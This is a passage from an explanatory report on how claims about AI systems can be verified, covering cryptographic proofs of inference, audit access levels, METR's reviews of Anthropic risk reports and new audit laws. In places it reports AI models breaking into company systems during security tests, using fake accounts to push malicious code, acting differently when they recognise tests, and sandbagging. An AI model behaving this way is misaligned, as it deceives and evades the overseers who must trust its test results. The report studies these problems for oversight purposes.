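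If a provider substitutes 1 per cent of its answers, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of catching it, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At Sable's estimated 6.4 cents per proof, those checks would cost about $19. If the provider substituted 10 per cent, 29 checks would give the same chance of detection. If it substituted one answer in a thousand, 300 checks would have only a 26 per cent chance of catching it, and reaching 95 per cent would take about 3,000.

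The formula assumes that checks always detect a substitution. If they detect only half of substitutions, the checker needs about twice as many checks. False alarms are a bigger problem for statistical tests. Suppose a test wrongly flags one honest answer in a hundred. In 300 checks, an honest provider would get about three flags and a provider that substituted 1 per cent of its answers would get about six, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Proofs are much better suited to sampling because a correct system doesn't reject honest proofs.

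The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove. It could send each answer with a commitment to the computation that produced it, and the checker could later choose a sample of answers for it to prove. A provider that had used another model for one of those answers would be unable to prove it and might refuse to try, so a refusal should count as a failure. The sample has to come from real customers' requests, since a provider might treat known auditors better.

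Penalties can make rare checks more effective. Anchuri and colleagues point out that a provider might decide substitution isn't worth the risk even if each answer has a low chance of exposing it. A customer could also agree to pay only for answers that pass a check.

### Proofs about training and agents' actions

Proving how a company trained a model takes much more computation, because each training step also involves working backwards through the model to adjust its weights. An earlier system called Kaizen took about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, a small image model, and training takes many steps. Xia and colleagues found that proving even one step of a lightweight form of fine-tuning on a 7-billion-parameter model took 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as the step itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving the finished model's test score instead. The developer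 commits to the model, the auditor then chooses test data, and the developer proves the score without revealing the model's weights. The parts of the calculation that the prototype covered took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof would have exposed the employee who typed 0.79 when the hiring model had scored 0.71, but it wouldn't show how the developer trained the model or on what data.

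*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes that before an agent carries out an action, it should attach a proof that the action satisfies a formal policy. The method turns the policy into a formula that equals zero if the action complies and is positive otherwise, with "and" becoming addition and "or" becoming multiplication. Suppose a firm lets its agent pay an invoice for €250, but only to account 17 or account 42. If p is the payment in euros and r is the account number, the formula is (p − 250)² + (r − 17)²(r − 42)². Paying €250 to account 42 gives 0, paying €260 to either permitted account gives 100, and paying €250 to account 43 gives 676. A bank could refuse any payment without a valid proof, and the proof could hide details such as the list of permitted accounts. Gabbay describes the mathematics but leaves many practical questions open, including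 how to audit the policies. The bank would also need independent evidence that the invoice was genuine.

### Whether the declared model is safe

A proof of inference shows that a provider ran the model it committed to, but not that the model is safe or as capable as its size suggests. If the committed weights contain a hidden backdoor, the proof still verifies. It also verifies under an attack described by Xia and colleagues, in which a provider keeps a model's advertised design and number of parameters but chooses weights that reduce most of the computation to almost nothing. Customers therefore also need evidence that someone tested the model with that exact commitment, and that the tests were good.

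Gabbay acknowledges that, similarly, a certificate doesn't show that the policy is the right one. In the payment example, the firm forgot to say that its agent may pay each invoice only once, so the agent could pay the same €250 twice, with a valid proof each time.

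## What outside auditors can see and how sure they can be

Someone has to read the payment policy in the last example and think about what it is for to notice that a rule is missing. Outside auditors can supply this kind of judgement, which signatures, logs and proofs cannot. They can also question a company's staff, find out how the company makes decisions, and examine systems it has never released.

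In May 2026, for example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, published an assessment of a risk report from Anthropic. Anthropic had argued in the report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, based partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". Its larger objection was that the survey was weak evidence about the risk even with the answers counted correctly. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in its own research that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. A signed and complete file of the answers would have had the same weaknesses.

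METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of the model supported that conclusion and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The claim was therefore probably true, but the report did not include enough evidence to establish it, and METR would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence.

Talking to staff can uncover problems that aren't in any record. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal documents and written answers, and let METR interview employees. METR's questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had miscommunicated about how its training methods might make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor.

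Even preparing for an outside check can expose missing records. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

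### Testing a model and auditing a company

A model test shows how one version of a model behaved under particular conditions. An audit of the company also covers the other models it runs, how it protects them and who decides to release them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the wider approach because an auditor can be right about the system they examined and wrong about the company's overall risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen:

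- The auditor examines the best-known product and misses a riskier system, such as an internal research model or a version made for one customer.
- The auditor tests one configuration, and the company serves another or later changes a filter, a tool or the system prompt.
- Each part is safe separately but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm as part of an agent that makes many tool calls.
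- The public service is secure but the training systems are not, so a thief could steal the model's weights and run it without any safeguards.

To avoid these errors, auditors would look at a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Knowing who wrote a document and what incentives they had helps an auditor judge how much to trust it.

METR tried this wider kind of assessment in a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study assessed the risk inside those companies from misaligned AI agents, meaning agents that pursue aims their developers did not intend. That risk depends partly on what the agents are allowed to do and who is watching them, which outsiders cannot learn by testing a public product. In a later exercise, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring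 Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) used deep access to OpenAI's code, documents and staff to look for weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents, and found several.

### What each kind of access allows

Early outside tests of leading models mostly relied on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send prompts and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors also need white-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations. With it, auditors can search more efficiently for prompts that produce harmful outputs, study how the model produces its answers, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. It recommended that auditors state what access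 they had, because readers cannot interpret a result without knowing this.

Brundage and colleagues build on this work. The kinds of access they describe support different conclusions:

| Access | What an auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the finished system | Find dangerous abilities and weak safeguards that standard tests bring out | Whether better prompts would have found more |
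| Queries with safeguards turned off | Estimate what the model could do if the safeguards failed | Whether the model is holding back |
| Weights and internals | Retrain the model and look inside it for signs that it is holding back | What other models the company has, and how it uses this one |
| Documents and logs | Compare policies with recorded decisions, and repeat some of the company's tests | Whether the company has left anything out |
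| Staff | Learn how people make decisions in practice, and ask about gaps in the documents | Whether the staff are candid and well informed |
| Records of computing power | Look for training runs or systems that the company did not mention | Whether the records are accurate |

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people. He told Krywko, in an interview for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them nothing, because they can't get anything done either way.

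An auditor with deep access could also leak the company's model weights or trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest precautions from other industries, such as having auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored laptops, and showing different auditors different parts of the material. The company should not be able to watch the tests. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against the company, as financial auditors do. This would reduce the incentive to withhold or lose inconvenient records.

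### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. In the table, each level includes the access provided by the levels below it. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Duration | Access | What auditors check | What they assume about honesty | Cost |
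|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off, and a little internal information | Dangerous abilities, basic safeguards, and obvious gaps between policies and documents | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some access to the internals of key systems, samples of training logs, records of computing power, safety cases, past incidents and staff in several departments | Whether the company's own tests hold up when repeated, whether practice follows policy, and whether customers get the audited model | The company is not actively deceiving them, and the areas they sample are typical | $1 million or more |
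| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data, relevant staff and internal messages about safety, with authority to examine anything | Major decisions as they happen, changes in model behaviour, and undisclosed training | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs throughout the company's infrastructure, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and altered hardware | The company may use great resources to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

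After three weeks of querying a system, an AAL-1 auditor might report finding no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A more skilled tester might still find that ability, and the company could have concealed a more dangerous model. Some other industries would not call a check this limited an audit, but Brundage and colleagues include it because it provides more evidence than a company's self-assessment.

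The company in the earlier example, which ran a safety test five times and published the only pass, might get through AAL-1. At AAL-2, the auditors would rerun some of the tests and check samples of the testing logs, so they would have a good chance of finding the four failures. They would be much less likely to find a model that the company had kept out of every document they saw.

AAL-3 should catch most concealment, but it could miss a scheme that corrupted the monitoring itself or involved several parties. The highest level uses methods from arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might one day need it to verify an AI safety agreement. It depends partly on hardware attestation, but attacks in 2025 showed that an owner with physical access can defeat this. The proposal therefore includes taking apart samples of the hardware to look for tampering, surprise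 inspections, and rewards for employees who report hidden computing.

For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, which might mean any company whose best system in the past year was within three months of the state of the art. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

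Any of these conclusions can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one stops being true. Auditors could examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to watch for changes in between.

### Systems that behave differently when tested

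All of these levels depend on tests, and a product may behave well during a test but not in normal use. In September 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised official emissions tests. The cars kept within the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. The deception came to light after university researchers drove the cars with measuring equipment on board.

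An AI company could likewise send auditors' requests to a more cautious model. Under AAL-2, auditors guard against this with a check similar to the road test. They statistically compare the model they examined with the one that answers customers.

Unlike the cars, an AI model may adapt to a test without anyone having programmed it to. In August 2026, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce reported an experiment in which it gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. When the user seemed to work for an AI company, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their reasoning was longer and more critical, though the effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that this is no longer visible in newer models and that researchers don't really know how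 to solve the problem.

Test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised that it was being tested. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute agree that newer models behaved better but disagree about why. Better training may have improved them, or they may have recognised the test. If they recognised it, their good results are weak evidence of how they will behave at work.

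Chiodo proposes sampling what a model does when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use doesn't let auditors anticipate problems. Sampling seems well suited to measuring common faults, but auditors can't wait for a rare, catastrophic fault to appear in the sample, so they also need some staged tests. Brundage and colleagues would have AAL-2 auditors examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

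### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published a long risk report about the models it had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. One section argued that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show that the argument had several layers:

- The models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
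- Severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely to exist without Anthropic's knowledge. The support for this came from experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how Anthropic had trained the models, and tests of the models themselves.
- If a model was misaligned after all, safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic was less confident about this for hidden misalignment that affected everything a model did, where it rated success only "somewhat likely".

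A conclusion supported by layers like these may hold even if one of them fails. Anthropic also listed ways it could be wrong, such as its models recognising tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR had been able to ask more in March, when it reviewed an earlier report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). The access for the October review seems to fall short even of AAL-1, which would have let METR query the models.

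METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But it reached this view mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The argument from limited capability will get weaker as models become more capable, so METR's conclusion about July's models does not apply to their successors.

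METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reassuring result is informative only if a dangerous model would probably have produced a different one. In an invented example, a company's methods might rate 95 per cent of safe models and 80 per cent of dangerous ones as "low risk". A reader who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that a model was dangerous should lower that estimate only to about 8.6 per cent after a "low risk" result, since 0.1 × 0.80 / (0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.086.

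Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. However, the public version of Anthropic's report left out some examples that METR had seen, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Deeper access and redacted evidence

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced in October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and publish its risk assessments. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six team members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

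The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk. A second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

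The November assessment therefore gave METR a firmer basis for its conclusions than the October review, but the public could check less of the reasoning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed this kind of arrangement in September. He wrote that the company could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact gives up on safety from the start. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redaction decisions will be political and commercial. She and Chiodo also worry that auditors who sit among a company's staff will become too friendly with them to criticise the company.

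METR's right to disclose redactions is a partial safeguard. Readers know roughly where they are relying on METR's judgement, but they can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. In Cotra's view, this would let outside scientists form their own opinions and make it easier to spot incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. Rival companies could also learn from one another's safety practices, which they find hard to discuss in private for legal and social reasons. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that METR doesn't publish everything. In its investigation of an earlier incident, for instance, METR described its methods but did not release its prompts or code.

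### Whether audit methods can keep up

Cotra also doubts that outsiders are ready to "verify" the safety of advanced AI. Companies' claims about losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to prove or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and good scores on existing tests may only show that training taught the model to pass them. Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form hypotheses about the risks and look for new evidence, than like inspectors who check a company's statements one by one.

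The criticism applies more to broad claims, such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", than to narrow ones, such as "the company followed its own release procedure". METR's reviews also suggest that auditors can do useful work before the methods are settled, because they can show that an argument doesn't support its conclusion. This is often easier than measuring the risk.

Brundage and colleagues share some of Cotra's concerns. They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of just confirming the company's, and they call for research and pilot projects to make the two highest levels possible. They also warn that auditing could turn into a box-ticking exercise or fall behind the technology.

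Finding enough qualified people may be harder. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because nobody can audit work they don't understand. By that standard, six people could cover only part of what a company like Anthropic does. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in the EconoTimes report that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

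### Whether companies act on the findings

An accurate audit does little good if the company ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of how companies and governments responded to outside evaluations. Its lead author, Stephen Casper, also led the 2024 paper on black-box access. The team collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

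The team classified 211 of the findings as adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the team's criteria for a significant risk. The team then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. It found none for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent).

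Companies may have fixed some of that 86 per cent of serious problems without announcing it, or announced fixes without crediting the evaluators, but outsiders can't tell these cases apart from neglect. A hospital that reads about a dangerous fault in a model it uses would often have no public way to learn whether the developer has dealt with it.

The team also found evidence of policymakers taking up only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one of those cases involved binding action. Casper and colleagues compared this with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that AI would benefit from similar formal rules on how companies must respond to findings, fix problems and let someone check the fixes.

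## Who requires, pays and supervises the auditors

Few laws require anyone to audit an AI developer, and fewer still require the developer to act on the findings. In July 2026, Illinois passed the first American law requiring such audits, but they won't begin until 2028. California will register auditors without requiring anyone to hire one. The European Union requires checks on certain systems before they go on sale but lets most companies check their own. The White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. Under nearly all these arrangements, the audited company chooses and pays the auditor.

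### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Its audit duty applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. California and New York use similar thresholds in laws that require transparency but no audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

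From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon, such as a biological weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Companies must also publish a report with each new model, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. An outside auditor checks compliance with these requirements every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later.

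The auditor checks the company largely against the company's own framework. The Act lists ten topics that the framework must cover, including the thresholds for deciding that a model is dangerous, but lets the company set those thresholds. A company could choose lax thresholds, keep to them and pass the audit. Compliance with a framework is easier to check than safety, but a clean report will be little evidence that the framework was good. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to implement them.

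The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist for financial audits, but there are hardly any for audits of frontier AI. The Act also doesn't specify an assurance level, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both comply.

Auditors can see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make them read it on its premises and restrict their notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. However, the Act doesn't define "financial interest" or limit how many years a company can keep the same auditor, and no official has to approve the company's choice of auditor.

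Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and material that bears on security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy and security allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. But the Act exempts unredacted reports "in the possession of" the agency or attorney general from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain one sometimes. A company must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

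Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. Brundage and colleagues expect a moderately thorough audit to cost at least about that much, so the fine for skipping one could be smaller than the auditor's bill. A company would probably worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit. These penalties apply to developers, and the Act sets none for an auditor who signs a careless report.

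### California

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an organisation or ending its designation, taking into account factors including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

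Developers don't have to use one of these organisations, and the office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary. An organisation may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, if the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

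The second bill creates the registry. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered" AI audit. SB 813 uses that term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so unregistered auditors could probably still carry out many voluntary safety tests. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor or refer the case to the attorney general.

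Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The digest of the final version says they are barred from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. Auditors who hope to be hired soon afterward therefore have some reason to be lenient, though a wider rule still forbids relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence.

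Neither state has a complete system. Illinois will require audits but won't keep a list of approved auditors, while California will keep a list but leave audits voluntary. Virginia's law only requires officials to study whether a system of verification organisations would work.

### Europe's conformity assessments

The EU's AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and accuracy. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

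| System | Who makes the assessment |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and most other uses that the Act lists as high-risk | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, whose provider fully applies EU-recognised standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems whose provider doesn't apply such standards in full, or for which none exist | An outside body |
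| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |
| General-purpose models | No conformity assessment |

The vendor in the earlier example, whose system ranks job applicants, would therefore assess itself. It would review its own quality system and technical documents, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which indicates to buyers that a product meets EU rules. No outsider has to review the system before the vendor attaches the mark, though national authorities can investigate later.

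A national authority designates the outside bodies, called notified bodies. They must be independent of the provider and may not sell the provider consultancy or have helped design the system, but the provider normally chooses and pays them. If police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. Any substantial change to a system requires a new assessment. These duties start on the same dates as the Act's logging rules.

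Under separate rules in the EU AI Act, makers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them for serious risks, but they don't have to hire an outside tester. Companies that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 agreed to use independent evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do it.

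### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the White House released an accord under which AI companies would monitor risks, set internal controls and bring in outsiders to assess whether the controls work. The accord gave no dates, but in December the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

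The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards that the auditors might check. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The commitments remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls the accord nonbinding.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped to design the controls under review, or agree a scope that left out the main risks. Desai recommends more formal assurance, including accreditation where appropriate. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and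 would gain from such a requirement, but the description of the gap seems right.

### Federal law and the states

Congress could replace the state laws with a national one. In June 2026, two members of the House published a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Its part on independent verification would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that large developers hire as auditors, according to DLA Piper. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state rules for three years, and that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

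A second proposal, the FRONTIER Act, followed on 23 July. It would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with heavier duties for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven bills, including one that provided for outside audits, had reached the House floor by 17 September.

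Illinois's agency can designate federal laws, regulations or guidance as equivalent to the state Act, and a company that complies with them then counts as complying with the Act. To qualify, the federal rules must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as Illinois's. The White House accord doesn't require anything, so it wouldn't qualify in its present form.

A federal body that licenses auditors would also have to be independent, because an administration that wants a company to succeed, or is in dispute with one, could put pressure on auditors through their licences. The Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, CAISI, is meant to operate independently, but its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

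### Why it matters who pays

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. A rough way to see the incentive is to compare two amounts. Let V be the profit the auditor expects from keeping the client and q the extra chance of losing it after an honest bad report. Let p be the chance that someone exposes a softened report, and L what exposure would cost the auditor. An auditor who cared only about money would soften the report when

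q × V > p × L

In a hypothetical case, future work for an AI company is worth $1 million to an auditor, and an honest report raises the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If a softened report has a 2 per cent chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost $5 million, softening costs $100,000 on average. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 6 per cent for honesty to cost the auditor less than softening.

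Few auditors would invent a result for money. Financial pressure more often affects smaller decisions, such as how many records to sample or whether to call a fault "material". Even if every auditor is honest, a company that can choose among several can pick the most lenient one.

Checks have failed badly in other industries where the company being checked paid the checker. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million from other work for it, and Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. Credit rating agencies took fees from the banks whose mortgage securities they rated. The official American inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Illinois and California both forbid fees that depend on the result, but Andersen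 had a reason to please Enron even without such a fee.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether changing these incentives works comes from pollution control. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has required many factories to hire outside environmental auditors since 1996. The factories chose and paid them, and the auditors sent their readings to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, describe a two-year randomised trial with 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 factories in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers and the regulator changed it in four ways:

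- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Other technical staff revisited a random sample of the factories and repeated the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements earned more.

In the control group, which kept the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements put the figure at 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Some auditors probably took no measurements at all, since the going rate for an audit was often less than the cost of doing one properly.

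Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked in both groups of factories during the trial reported more truthfully in those under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives and not simply from better auditors.

Treated factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much emissions vary between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. Gujarat later began assigning auditors at random.

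The treated factories received several changes together, so the trial can't cleanly separate their effects. A regulator that copied only the random assignment might not get the same result.

### How far the trial applies to AI

An AI company that hires its own auditor under the Illinois Act creates much the same incentive problem as the control factories in Gujarat did, though the Act adds a few rules on independence. Gujarat's old system also had safeguards, including the regulator's power to strike off dishonest auditors, but they evidently weren't enough.

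A factory chimney's emissions have a legal limit, and a second team can return and measure them again. But as Cotra points out, there is no settled measure of the risk that a model will evade human control. Two competent, honest auditors could disagree about that risk, so a gap between their findings wouldn't show that one had softened the report. Repeat checks should work better for narrower questions. A second team could rerun a random fifth of the safety tests, or check the same release records for the approvals.

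Random assignment would also be harder with so few AI companies and auditors. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many interchangeable auditors, while the White House accord has six signatories and only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. If a regulator had three auditors to choose from, and one advised the company and another lacked the skills, only one would be left to assign. Each extra team that rechecks an audit also needs access to secrets that the company doesn't want to share.

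Finally, the factories cut pollution because they expected the regulator, which could fine them or have them closed, to act on the readings. Truthful reports about AI will change companies' behavior less if the worst likely consequence is a $1 million penalty. The Belfer Center found that companies publicly answered few serious evaluation results, which suggests that truthful reporting alone doesn't achieve much.

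### New York City's bias audits

New York City has the longest experience with a law requiring outside audits of AI. Since July 2023, it has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

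The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.2 and keep using the tool. The law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an audit under it could have missed the earlier vendor's hidden instruction to prefer younger applicants.

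For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't show that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement, and city rules define this narrowly. An employer with no report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool didn't count, or might be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, so the claim that these employers comply is, in Zhao's terms, undecidable.

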